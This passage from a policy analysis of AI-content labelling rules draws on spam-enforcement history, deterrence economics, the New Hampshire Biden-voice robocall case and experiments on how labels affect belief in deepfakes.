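Pornographic spam seems to have declined. At one large provider it fell from 23% of incoming email in January and February 2004 to 6% in the same months of 2005. The FTC thought law enforcement and better filters had probably both contributed. But the agency filed its first complaint under the label rule only on 3 January 2005, so penalties can explain little of the fall. The threat of penalties might explain more, because the rule had been in force since May 2004.

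That first complaint targeted a network of companies and individuals. *Canning Porn Spam* (Fallows, 2005) reported that within ten days a federal court in Nevada had frozen their assets and ordered them to stop sending the messages. In July 2005 the FTC announced charges against seven more companies, four of which settled at once for a total of $1.159 million. TJ Web Productions later paid $465,000 and Cyberheat $413,000, bringing the six settlements to about $2.04 million.

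These seven companies paid affiliates to bring customers to their websites, and the affiliates sent the spam. The FTC argued that anyone who pays for a message has "initiated" it under the CAN-SPAM Act, so it could charge the companies without first catching the senders. Jonathan Kraden, an FTC lawyer, said in Internet News' *Microsoft* that the agency expected a bigger impact from pursuing the companies that funded the spam. The EU's labelling duty is narrower on this point, because it doesn't cover every client who pays for AI-made advertising.

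### Three hurdles after the violation

Congress had also asked whether rewarding informants would help catch spammers. The FTC's *A CAN-SPAM Informant Reward System* (2004) drew on more than 60 of the agency's spam cases and described three hurdles.

Investigators first had to identify the sender, which the FTC considered the greatest challenge. Spammers faked the sender's address, routed messages through other organisations' badly secured servers, or took over strangers' computers, sometimes hundreds of thousands at a time. Industry experts estimated that as much as 90% of spam was untraceable. The agency could often file a complaint in a typical telemarketing fraud after issuing one demand for records or none, but a single spam case could require dozens. Tracing the payments worked better, because most spam directed the recipient to a website that sold something, and someone collected the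 money.

After tracing spam to a company, the FTC had to prove that a particular person was responsible. People who ran spam operations often put one or more companies between themselves and the messages. The agency then had to show that they had taken part, or that they controlled the company and knew what it was doing.

The last obstacle was collecting the money. The CAN-SPAM Act allowed civil penalties of up to $11,000 per violation, but a large judgment is worth little if the defendant cannot pay or has moved the money abroad. In the Phoenix Avatar case, the defendants agreed to a $230,000 judgment but had to pay only $20,000.

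The FTC doubted that amateur investigators could help much. They might notice that several spam campaigns had a common source, but their inferences would rarely be admissible evidence, and they could not force banks to hand over records. Insiders would know more, and the agency thought rewards of $100,000 to $250,000 might persuade some to talk, but it was unsure how many would risk prosecution or retaliation.

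### What carries over to AI content

These hurdles also apply to someone who posts an unlabelled deepfake, but deepfakes differ from spam in several ways, some of which favour the deceiver.

Anyone who opened an unlabelled commercial email could see that it was an advertisement and that the label was missing. A successful deepfake looks like a real recording, so someone has to recognise it as AI-generated before they can know that it breaks a labelling rule and start looking for its maker.

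Tracing payments will also work less often. People who run fake celebrity endorsements and investment scams have to tell victims where to send money, so the FTC's July 2005 approach might work against the businesses behind these schemes. But the mayoral video doesn't sell anything, and the candidate's rivals, who benefit from it, may have had nothing to do with it.

The main advantage AI regulators have over email regulators is that providers can label content themselves. The mayoral video was made with a commercial generator, whose provider can mark every file by default, whereas spammers wrote their own messages and no company involved in the writing could have added "ADV:" for them. The state email laws therefore resemble an AI law that contains only the deployer's duty to disclose. Their failure is a strong reason to doubt that such a duty would deter deceivers, but it is little evidence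 about marks that providers add.

An AI provider that keeps logs can also help investigators trace a file to an account and a payment card. Spammers had ways to avoid being traced, and people who use AI to deceive have similar ones, such as paying with a stolen card or running an open model at home.

### A counterpart to sender authentication

Instead of labels, the FTC wanted the industry to develop email authentication. At the time, a sender could put almost any address on a message. Authentication by domain (the part of the address after the @ sign) lets the receiving provider check that a message with an ftc.gov address really came from ftc.gov, though not which person there wrote it. This doesn't rely on spammers to incriminate themselves, because honest senders prove where their mail comes from and providers can treat the rest with more suspicion. Spammers can register domains too,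 often under false names, so the FTC also wanted services that would rate senders' reputations.

A provider's mark on AI content has a similar limit, but deceivers want to remove the mark, whereas honest email senders want to keep authentication because it helps their mail get delivered.

Signed provenance metadata on genuine recordings is a closer counterpart. A news organisation that signs its footage has good reason to keep the signature intact, and viewers or platforms could be more wary of footage without one. ITIF proposed something similar in place of AI labels.

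Email had an advantage because a few companies could decide how to treat unauthenticated mail. Nine providers controlled over 60% of the US market for consumer accounts. Large social networks have similar power over video, but most genuine photographs and videos reach viewers without a signature, so a network that treated every unsigned file as suspect would mostly inconvenience honest users.

Even widespread signing might not expose the mayoral video, which is made to look like a secret recording. Someone who leaked a real one would probably want to stay anonymous, so viewers would not expect a signature.

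## How the risk of punishment enters a deceiver's choice

Most spammers who left off the "ADV:" label never faced a penalty, and they probably didn't expect one. People who study crime have argued for more than two centuries about whether a bigger fine would deter people in that position, or only a better chance of having to pay it.

### The expected penalty

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, the economist Gary Becker (1974) treated an offence as an ordinary choice under uncertainty. He argued that people offend when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. On this view, offenders have much the same motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

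Call the gain G, the punishment converted into money F, and the chance of punishment s. The offender's expected utility is

s × U(G − F) + (1 − s) × U(G)

where U is the satisfaction that the person gets from a given sum. For someone indifferent to risk this comes to G − sF, so the offence pays whenever the gain exceeds sF, the expected penalty. Suppose a fake is worth €1,000 to its maker, who has a 5% chance of paying a €10,000 fine. The expected penalty is €500, so making the fake pays. Doubling the fine would remove the profit, and so would doubling the chance of paying it.

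Catching offenders is expensive, while raising a fine costs the state almost nothing. Becker pointed out that if offenders were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and punish those few very heavily. A labelling law with a maximum fine in the millions and a handful of inspectors would be an example of that policy.

Becker doubted that real offenders were indifferent to risk. Judges had long said that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and early statistical work on seven serious crimes in the United States mostly supported this. In Becker's model, this holds only if offenders like risk. Such offenders prefer a small chance of a heavy punishment to a larger chance of a light one with the same average punishment, so raising the chance of punishment deters them more than raising the punishment by the same percentage.

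### Certainty and severity

In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin explains the pattern without assuming that offenders like risk. People who are arrested can lose friends, work and reputation even if the sentence is light. Much of what offenders stand to lose therefore depends on whether they are caught.

Nagin's review contains considerable evidence against relying on severe punishment to deter crime. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on gun homicides. In Florida, penalties rise sharply on a person's eighteenth birthday, but offending hardly changes. Under California's "three strikes" law, however, arrest rates were about 20% lower among people for whom the next serious conviction meant 25 years or more in prison. Nagin still thinks the research shows little benefit, possibly none, from lengthening sentences that are already long.

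The evidence that a higher chance of being caught deters crime comes largely from policing. When police doubled their patrols at randomly chosen trouble spots in Minneapolis, calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence*, a summary for policymakers that draws on an earlier review by Nagin, calls the chance of being caught "a vastly more effective deterrent than even draconian punishment".

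Nagin's conclusion is narrower than that slogan. The chance of punishment is the product of the chances that the police catch the offender, prosecutors bring a case, a court convicts, and a penalty follows. Nearly all the evidence concerns the first. For a labelling rule, catching the offender means finding the person. Recognising a video as AI-generated is only a step towards that, and a platform could become very good at it without making any anonymous deceiver feel more at risk of arrest.

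Street crime is also an imperfect guide to deception. When German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, but crimes like fraud were less affected. Visible patrols had probably done less to deter people who committed their crimes off the street.

Researchers agree less about how much the speed of punishment matters. Tyler (2024), reviewing work on how people perceive the risk of punishment, ranked speed second, behind certainty and ahead of severity. Nagin thinks even the theory is ambiguous, since someone facing prison might want to serve the sentence sooner. That reason doesn't apply to fines, which are the penalty in most labelling laws.

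### Punishment and denial

In Becker's model, an offender keeps the gain from a crime even if convicted, so a burglar's profit is G − F after a conviction and G without one. Deception often works differently, because recognising a fake can destroy its value before anyone finds out who made it. If viewers learn within an hour that the mayoral video is AI-generated, its maker gains little even if never identified.

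Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it less likely to succeed, while deterrence by punishment discourages it through the expected penalty. Denial requires only that someone recognise the content in time and remove it or tell viewers, whereas punishment requires identifying the deceiver, bringing a case and collecting the penalty. A labelling law can contribute to both, and a model of disclosure on platforms can show how much each adds to deterrence.

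### A creator who can disclose or conceal

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, modelled people who earn money from posts on a platform such as YouTube. The platform requires them to label AI content, checks posts with an imperfect detector and penalises those it catches hiding AI use. Five quantities decide whether someone who has used AI admits it:

- v is the value of the content when viewers don't know that AI made it. Human-made content has a value of 1.
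- f is the fraction of that value left once the content carries an AI label.
- k is the fraction of the remainder that survives if the platform exposes a creator who hid the AI use. At k = 0.8, the creator keeps 80% of it.
- b is the detection probability.
- p is the penalty, in the same units as v.

The platform's commission and the cost of production affect both options equally, so they drop out of the comparison. A creator who discloses earns fv. One who conceals earns b(fkv − p) + (1 − b)v: the reduced value minus the penalty if the platform notices, and the full value if it doesn't. Disclosure pays when

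fv ≥ b(fkv − p) + (1 − b)v

and solving for the penalty gives

p ≥ [(1 − b)v − fv(1 − bk)] / b

If v = 1, b = 0.6 and k = 0.8, a creator who would lose half the value by labelling (f = 0.5) earns 0.5 by disclosing. Without a penalty, concealing earns 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.64. To deter concealment, the expected penalty must be at least the difference of 0.14, so the penalty itself must be at least 0.14 / 0.6, or about 0.23. Creators who would lose less than about 23% of the value to a label (f above 0.77) disclose even without a penalty.

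A fake secret recording is worthless with a label on it, so a deceiver has f = 0. Disclosing earns nothing and concealing earns 0.4 before any penalty, so the threshold rises to 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. A penalty of only about two-thirds of what the fake would have earned should therefore be enough to discourage it.

### The chance that a penalty arrives

The threshold is so low because Wu and colleagues assume that every creator the platform catches bears the penalty. This is reasonable for their subject, since a platform can demote a post, stop its advertising income or close the account without asking a court. But those penalties can't exceed what the account is worth to its owner. An account opened last week under an invented name is worth almost nothing, while an engagement farm with half a million followers has much more to lose.

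A fine has the opposite problem, since it can be very large but may never reach anyone. Let q be the sanction probability, the chance that the penalty reaches the person responsible once someone has detected the content. Wu and colleagues have no such term. With it, the expected penalty becomes bqp, and the threshold for a deceiver becomes

p ≥ (1 − b)v / (bq)

At q = 0.05 this is 13.3, twenty times the earlier figure. The 5% is an illustration, not an estimate, but it doesn't require very pessimistic assumptions. A one-in-five chance of identifying the maker, even odds of proving the case and even odds of collecting the money together give 5%. Industry experts once told the FTC that as much as 90% of spam was untraceable, which would have put q for spam at about 10% before counting the chance that a case would fail in court. q is lower still when the deceiver lives in another country.

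The model also requires b to exceed one half, which is the accuracy of a coin toss. Real platforms can do worse than that at catching undeclared content while rarely accusing honest users. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' audit, platforms had labelled about a third of the deepfakes. The formula still works at such rates:

| Detection probability (b) | Penalty needed if it always arrives (q = 1) | If it arrives half the time (q = 0.5) | If it arrives one time in twenty (q = 0.05) |
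|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.3 | 13.3 |
| One third | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 18 | 180 |

All the penalties are multiples of what the fake would be worth to its maker if nobody recognised it. Detection matters more here than the sanction probability because it both exposes the deceiver to a penalty and destroys the fake's value. At a sanction probability q of 0.05, raising the detection probability b from one third to 0.6 cuts the necessary penalty from 40 to 13.3. Achieving the same cut by pursuing offenders harder would require tripling q to 0.15.

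These thresholds look high compared with some actual maximum fines. The EU freelancer with a turnover of €40,000 faces at most €1,200. With b = 0.6, that fine would deter fakes worth up to €1,800 to their maker if it were always imposed, but only those worth up to €90 if q = 0.05.

Some of the model's other simplifications make the rule look better than it would in practice. The model assumes that platforms detect content before it has earned anything, but a video may earn most of its value in its first few hours. If half the value has already accrued when the platform acts, the threshold at b = 0.6 and q = 0.05 rises from 13.3 to 23.3. Wu and colleagues also assume that human creators can clear themselves of a false accusation at no cost, so the model includes no reason to be cautious about accusing people.

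Their creators also always post something. Those who would lose the most from an AI label often go back to making content by hand, which a deceiver can't do because no genuine recording of the candidate's promise exists. A deceiver's honest alternative is to post nothing. This leaves the threshold almost unchanged, because posting nothing earns zero, and so does posting a worthless labelled fake, apart from the small cost of making it.

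### Why a platform might stop punishing

Wu and colleagues found that a platform gains by requiring disclosure, instead of relying on its detector alone, only when AI content is of middling quality and saves creators a moderate amount of money. If the platform does require disclosure, its most profitable penalty depends on how good AI content is. While the content is still fairly weak, the platform sets the penalty high enough that nobody conceals their use of AI. As the content improves, the platform tolerates some concealment, and eventually its best penalty is zero.

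Their formulas can be applied to a case with b = 0.6 and k = 0.8 as before, a platform commission of 30%, and a production cost of 0.5 for human work and half that for AI work. When AI content is exactly as valuable as human content, the best penalty is about 0.11. It rises to 0.31 when AI content is worth 1.3 times as much and stays there until the ratio reaches about 1.9. Beyond that ratio, the best penalty is zero, nobody in the model makes content by hand, and about 77% of creators hide their use of AI.

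The platform behaves this way because it earns a share of what viewers' attention is worth, and viewers value content less when they learn that AI made it. Exposing concealed AI content therefore costs the platform money, so better detection lowers its profit once AI content is good enough to make concealment tempting.

Even the penalty of 0.11 is well below the 0.67 needed to deter a deceiver. The platform's profit doesn't reflect the harm to a candidate who loses an election or to voters who believed the clip. The model is only theoretical, and real platforms also worry about advertisers, regulators and their reputation, but it gives a reason to doubt that they will punish concealment hard enough voluntarily. This makes India's threat to remove a network's legal immunity more sensible, because the network then has something to lose if it ignores concealment.

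### When the deception is already a crime

Much covert misuse is illegal whether or not the content is labelled. A separate labelling offence might still help deter it, either by adding to the penalty or by giving prosecutors an easier case to prove.

The extra penalty for omitting a label is usually small compared with the prison sentence a fraudster already risks. Adding another violation also doesn't help anyone find the offender, as the FTC argued about spam.

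Ease of proof is more promising. The Federal Communications Commission's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), discussed below, lists the five elements of common-law fraud: a false statement, about something that matters, by someone who knows it is false and intends to deceive, and a victim who acts on it. For a labelling offence, the authorities need to prove none of these, only that AI made the content, that the label was missing and that this person had a duty to add it. They could therefore act against a fake investment advertisement before anybody had lost money.

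But proving the labelling offence requires showing that AI made the recording, which is irrelevant to fraud. The mayoral candidate can prove that the conversation never happened, which would establish the lie but wouldn't rule out a skilled impressionist. Without a mark, a provider's log or a confession, the labelling offence could be harder to prove than the fraud.

Sexual images of real people humiliate the victim even when labelled, so f is close to 1, and in the model an abuser would add the label without any penalty. Only a ban on the images themselves, like the EU's, helps. Deceiving voters is a more interesting test, because the lie usually needs to stay hidden and election offences can be hard to prove. The best-documented American case is from New Hampshire.

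### The cloned Biden voice in New Hampshire

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, 9,581 phone calls went out to likely Democratic voters. A voice resembling President Joe Biden's told them to "save" their vote for November, implying that voting in the primary would use it up. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script. A street magician he knew made the recording for $150 with software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. Kramer made the calls appear to come from the phone number of a local Democrat who was campaigning for Biden.

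People recognised the fake almost at once. Confused recipients began ringing the Democrat that evening, and the White House confirmed the next day that the president had not recorded the message. The three voters who later sued had all realised that the caller wasn't Biden, and all three voted. Detection was unusually easy because the caller impersonated a president to thousands of people, which few deceivers do.

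Finding Kramer took a little longer. The FCC, which regulates US telephone services, worked with state attorneys general and an industry group that traces illegal calls. Lingo Telecom, which first put many of the calls on the network, named Life Corporation as its customer. Life identified a related firm, Voice Broadcasting, and named Kramer as the client in its answer to a subpoena dated 7 February, 17 days after the calls. Investigators followed the telephone companies' records and did not need a watermark. The mayoral clip would leave fewer records to follow, only the social network's sign-up and connection data and whatever the generator's provider had logged.

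Kramer doesn't seem to have expected this. The magician said in a sworn declaration that Kramer told him nobody could trace the call because it showed a false number. If so, Kramer thought s was close to zero, and no maximum fine would have deterred him much. He later said that he had wanted to provoke regulation of AI, in which case he planned to be exposed. But he kept quiet for five weeks, and didn't admit responsibility until three days after the magician went to the press.

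Four sets of proceedings followed:

| Proceeding | Basis | Result | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC against Lingo Telecom | FCC rules for telephone companies | Settlement, August 2024 | Lingo agreed to pay $1 million |
| FCC against Kramer | False caller ID, with intent to defraud or cause harm | $6 million fine, September 2024 | Kramer refused to pay |
| New Hampshire against Kramer | Voter suppression; impersonating a candidate | Acquittal on all 22 counts, June 2025 | None |
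| League of Women Voters and three voters against Kramer and three companies | Federal voting and telephone laws; two state laws on political calls | Companies settled; judgment against Kramer, November 2025 | Kramer owes $22,500 and said he would not pay |

The FCC based its fine on false caller ID, not on the cloned voice. The law it applied bans sending false caller ID with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value, whatever the call's content. Congress had made this easier to prove than ordinary fraud, since the FCC did not need to show that anybody had believed the message. The agency charged $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had checked, then doubled the total because the conduct was deliberate, harmful and egregious. It treated the misuse of AI as a further reason for a heavier penalty.

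Like a provider's mark on an AI file, caller ID automatically attaches information about a call's origin, and the offence is falsifying that information. This offence is closer to China's ban on forging or removing labels than to a duty to add one.

New Hampshire's attorney general, John Formella, hoped the criminal charges against Kramer would "send a strong deterrent signal", according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024). Each voter-suppression count carried up to seven years in prison. Kramer had admitted arranging the calls, but a jury acquitted him, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reported. According to CBS News, the defence argued that the primary was a straw poll outside the voter-suppression law because the national party had not sanctioned it. The defence also argued that Kramer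 had not impersonated a candidate, because Biden was not a declared candidate and the message never gave his name.

A labelling offence would have avoided both arguments. Prosecutors would have had to show only that the voice was synthetic and that the call didn't say so, and they had emails and a confession. The case is good evidence that such an offence can be easier to prove, at least against someone investigators have already found. But nobody can be certain which argument persuaded the jury, and a jury sympathetic to Kramer might have acquitted him of a lesser charge too.

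New Hampshire already had a law close to a labelling rule, one of two state laws in the civil case. It requires recorded political messages to identify who is sending and paying for them, whether the voice is human or synthetic. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) found Kramer liable under it and recommended $7,500 for each of the three voters, which a judge approved in the court's *Order* (2025). The missing identification accounts for $3,000 of each award, or $9,000 in all, compared with a $6 million fine for the false caller ID. The case doesn't show how the law would fare in a contested trial, because Kramer never appeared, so the court took the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true.

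Insurance Journal (2025) reported in December that he had refused to pay the FCC and would not pay the voters, whose lawsuit he dismissed as a publicity stunt. The FCC cannot force him to pay on its own. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the agency's power to issue fines without a jury trial, partly because its orders do not compel payment. The agency cannot seize assets or garnish income, and has to ask the Justice Department to sue anyone who refuses to pay, as Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains. The telephone carriers in that case had paid first and challenged the fines afterwards, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion. Large companies with licences to protect tend to do that, but a consultant with a grievance has less reason to.

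The Justice Department sometimes sues. It won a court judgment for nearly $10 million against a man named Rhodes over thousands of calls with false caller ID. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Court Enters $9.9M Penalty and Injunction*, the US attorney for Montana said that the person behind such calls "usually escapes accountability". Even after winning a judgment, the government still has to collect the money. Nagin's review suggests that the imminent threat of a short spell in jail can help, since it made people much more likely to pay overdue fines in a randomised trial.

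Kramer still spent a year under indictment, the civil judgment bars him from making similar calls anywhere in the country, and his name is now attached to the episode. For a consultant who depends on clients, those consequences might matter more than a fine he never pays. This case cannot show whether they discouraged other consultants, because a call that someone decided not to make leaves no record.

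None of these proceedings targeted the magician, who said he hadn't known what the recording was for. Kramer confirmed this. Fraud and voter-suppression laws generally don't apply to a helper who knows nothing of the plan, but a duty to label can. Under the EU's rules, someone who makes a deepfake for a fee is probably a deployer, regardless of what they believe the customer will do with it. Unlike a deceiver's gain, the magician's $150 didn't depend on how long the fake fooled listeners, so Becker's simpler calculation applies to him. With a maximum fine of about $1,200, a one-in-eight chance of paying it would cancel his profit.

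## How labels on honest content affect belief in unlabelled fakes

The calculations so far assume that an undetected fake is worth the same to its maker whether or not other posts carry labels, and that a labelled fake is worth nothing. Both assumptions are doubtful. Labelling might lead viewers to trust unlabelled posts more, which would raise the reward for leaving labels off. And a fake may still persuade people who know it is fake.

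People who get used to seeing labels on AI content may start to assume that unlabelled content is real, which would help deceivers who leave their fakes unlabelled. Rory Mulcahy, a marketing researcher at the University of the Sunshine Coast (UniSC), and three co-authors call this a "boomerang effect" in UniSC's *New EU laws make AI content labels compulsory*.

### From implied truth to implied authenticity

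The idea that labels can raise belief in unlabelled content comes from research on fact-checking. In 2020 the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported that warnings on some false headlines lowered belief in those headlines but raised belief in headlines without warnings, which they called the implied truth effect. Readers may have assumed that an unflagged headline had passed a check. In the first experiment, on a scale from 0 to 1, warnings lowered belief in flagged headlines by 0.032 and raised belief in unflagged headlines by 0.011, about a third as much. Explaining the labelling policy to participants doesn't remove the effect, according to the literature review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026).

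The implied authenticity effect is the tendency to trust unlabelled content more because other content carries AI labels. A fact-check warning is about whether a claim is true, whereas an AI label is about how the content was made. These are separate questions, since a true story can have an AI illustration and a real photograph can have a false caption. For the mayoral video, they are nearly the same question, because a genuine recording would mean the candidate made the promise. A viewer who takes the missing label as a sign of a real recording will therefore believe the lie as well.

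### Does labelling some content help the rest?

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested this on 877 German Instagram users. Each saw 12 Instagram-style posts, six with real news photographs and six with images made or altered with AI, such as one of Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in a boxing ring. A control group saw no labels. Two other groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, chosen at random, reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants then rated how likely it was that the event shown had really happened.

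On a scale from 0 to 1, labelling an AI image lowered its rating by about 0.09 (0.27 standard deviations), whatever the label's wording. Ratings of unlabelled images, which included both real photographs and fakes, rose by 0.019 (0.057 standard deviations), about a fifth as much. Belief in the real photographs rose by 0.024, which was statistically significant, and belief in the unlabelled fakes rose by 0.011, which was not. The study was too small to establish whether these two effects really differ. It found that labels made people slightly more willing to believe real photographs, which is a benefit, but did not establish whether they also made people more willing to believe unlabelled fakes.

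Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, varied the truth of a claim independently of whether its image was AI-made. They asked 1,354 people in the US and the EU to judge 24 posts, which combined true and false claims with human-made and AI-made images. One group saw no labels, and another saw correct labels on all the AI images. For the last group, a third of the AI images had no label and a third of the human-made images were wrongly labelled as AI-made.

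Participants seem to have taken the label as a sign that a claim was false. They rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time if the image had a label and 82.1% if it didn't. But they also became less willing to believe true claims with labelled images, and they more often believed false claims illustrated with human-made images when labels were in use. None of these laws require an AI label on an old photograph with a false caption, so a deceiver can switch to one without breaking a labelling rule and, on this evidence, gain a little from the labels on other people's posts.

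The researchers also conclude that labels make people more likely to fall for unlabelled AI images. This is plausible, but their evidence for it is weaker. The group that saw mistaken labels did worse on false claims with AI images than the group that saw correct ones. Some of those images lacked the label that had helped the other group, so the same gap would appear even if a missing label had no effect on anyone.

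Other results are mixed. In two experiments with 11,044 respondents, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labelling only some AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found almost no overall effect on unlabelled AI images of political subjects. They attribute this to two effects that cancelled out, as labels implied that the remaining images were authentic but also made people more sceptical of images in general. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that an earlier study of AI labels on headlines also found no spillover to unlabelled content.

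The implied authenticity effect is probably real in some settings, but it looks small. In the disclosure model, the penalty needed to deter a deceiver rises in proportion to the value of an unrecognised fake. If, for illustration, other people's labels made each such fake worth 5% more, the penalty would also have to rise by 5%. At a detection probability of 60%, raising detection by about one percentage point would offset that increase.

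### Labelled fakes that still persuade

The other assumption, that a label destroys a fake's value, holds up less well. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made a video much like the mayoral one, in which a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admits to taking a bribe. In one experiment, 86.5% of participants who saw the deepfake without a warning judged him guilty based on it, compared with 47.1% of those who first read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". The figure was 10.4% for a control version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words, so roughly half of the video's effect survived the warning.

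A later experiment used a fake video of a vegan influencer confessing to having eaten meat. With a warning, the share of participants who relied on the video fell from 87.5% to 56.0%. Half of the 30 warned participants who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it, so disbelief in the warning doesn't explain why people kept doing so.

These groups were small, with 34 and 50 people receiving the specific warning. The official, the bribe and the video were also all invented, so participants may have treated the confession as part of a story and judged the official guilty as they would a character in a film. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

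*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake witness accuse a politician of being the driver. A warning reduced belief in his guilt, but warned participants still thought him guiltier than people who had seen no video. In the second experiment, some were also told that the witness had fraud convictions. Even together, the warning and the convictions removed only about half of the video's effect. This case was fictional too, and the warning appeared alone on screen for at least five seconds, so it had far more attention than a label on a phone is likely to get.

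Damage to a real candidate might last in the same way. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports on a study in which deepfakes lowered support for the targeted politicians even among viewers who suspected the videos were fake. Fact-checks did not fully undo the harm.

Labels seem to do even less against written arguments. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved readers' views by 9.74 points on average, and labels made no significant difference, although 92% of participants believed the labels. In the UK, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a label made an article seem less accurate but did not change support for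 the policy it described. These results are less surprising than the deepfake results, since an argument can be good whoever wrote it, whereas a video of a confession matters only if the confession happened.

A deceiver has less to lose from detection if a labelled fake keeps some of its value. Suppose it keeps half, whether the maker or the platform adds the label. At a detection probability of 60%, hiding the AI origin then yields 0.7 of the full value on average before any penalty, compared with 0.4 if a label removed all the value. Labelling the fake openly yields 0.5. A large enough penalty for not labelling could push the maker to label the fake, but it could not reduce the value of the labelled fake, which complies with the rule. Taking away that remaining half requires a platform that removes the clip, or a law against the deception itself.

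The International AI Safety Report cites a study in which labels raised recognition of AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%. The 21.6% comes from *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023), in which participants were warned that at least one of five videos was a deepfake, but not which one. A random pick would be right 20% of the time, so the warned participants did little better than guessing. Lewis and colleagues conclude that warnings don't enable people to spot the flaws by looking closer. Viewers who can't spot the flaws have to rely on whether a video is labelled.

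### What a missing label should tell a viewer

Suppose a feed contains 1,000 posts. People made 800 of them without AI, and for simplicity all 800 are honest. AI made the other 200, of which 150 are harmless and 50 are deceptive. Before any labelling, the chance that a post is deceptive is 5%.

Bayes' rule gives the chance once the viewer sees that a post has no label:

P(deceptive | no label) = P(no label | deceptive) × P(deceptive) / P(no label)

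If honest users label half of the harmless AI posts and deceivers label nothing, 925 posts remain unlabelled. The chance is 1 × 0.05 / 0.925, or 5.4%. The other cases work the same way:

| Which posts carry labels | Unlabelled posts | Chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made | Chance that it is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20% | 5.0% |
| Half of the harmless AI posts | 925 | 13.5% | 5.4% |
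| All of the harmless AI posts | 850 | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| All of the harmless AI posts and half of the deceptive ones | 825 | 3.0% | 3.0% |

As honest users label more of their AI content, viewers are right to think that an unlabelled post is less likely to be AI-made. The chance falls from 20% to 5.9%. But the chance that the post is deceptive rises slightly, because harmless posts have left the unlabelled pool while all 50 deceptive ones remain. The implied authenticity effect comes from mistaking the first change for the second, which is easy to do because "probably not AI" sounds reassuring.

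A missing label is reassuring only if deceptive posts are labelled too, though not many need to be. If all the harmless AI posts have labels, detection has to catch just eight of the 50 deceptive ones to return an unlabelled post's chance of being deceptive to 5%. If it catches half, the chance falls to 3.0%. Reassurance therefore depends on how often platforms find undeclared fakes, and on whether they find the kind the viewer is looking at. A platform that catches fake celebrity advertisements but misses fake secret recordings gives voters no reason to trust the mayoral video.

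The experiments resemble the last row of the table more than the third. Pawelczyk and colleagues labelled half of the fakes, which left nine unlabelled posts, three of them fake. Someone who knew these numbers should have raised their confidence that an unlabelled image was real from 50% to 67%. Participants didn't know them, and their ratings rose by only about two points. They were right to trust unlabelled images more in that setting, and if anything their trust rose too little. The boomerang effect that Mulcahy and colleagues fear requires a feed in which honest people label their AI content and the fakes go unlabelled. Neither Pawelczyk and colleagues nor Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested such a feed.

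### When genuine recordings carry marks

Signing genuine recordings, the counterpart to email authentication, could make a missing mark a reasonable ground for suspicion, but only once signing is close to universal. In the example, if all the harmless AI posts have labels, deceivers label nothing, and 10% of the 800 human-made posts carry visible signatures, a post with neither a label nor a signature has a 6.5% chance of being deceptive. That chance rises to 11% if half of the human-made posts are signed, and to 38% if 90% are.

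Some evidence suggests that viewers would respond to marks of authenticity. When Pennycook and colleagues added a "verified" label to some headlines, the implied truth effect disappeared. Pawelczyk and colleagues propose testing a "human-made" label in the same way. YouTube already shows a "captured with a camera" notice when a file's C2PA record supports it. But people can misread these marks too. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a study in which participants confused the credibility of a picture with the credibility of its provenance notice.

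The evidence that a missing mark would arouse suspicion is indirect. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 UK adults the same article with either a real agency photograph or a matching AI image. Many who saw the real photograph thought it was synthetic, and demand for the outlet's newsletter was about 10 points lower among people who believed this. Clark and Lewandowsky attached their deepfake warning to a genuine video of the same bribery confession, and the share who judged the official guilty based on the video fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. Doubt about a real recording can evidently protect a guilty person, and that doubt would spread widely if people assumed that anything unsigned was fake. Even if 90% of human-made posts were signed, 80 of the 130 posts with no mark of any kind would be genuine.

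## How undeclared AI content is detected

A journalist who suspects that AI made the mayoral video can check their copy for provenance metadata or a watermark, ask providers to search their records, run a classifier, or investigate the clip the way reporters checked doubtful photographs before AI. Platforms and regulators have the same options but different access to them. Metadata, watermarks and records exist only if a provider created them. Classifiers work on any file but make far more mistakes, and human investigation is slow.

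### Provenance metadata

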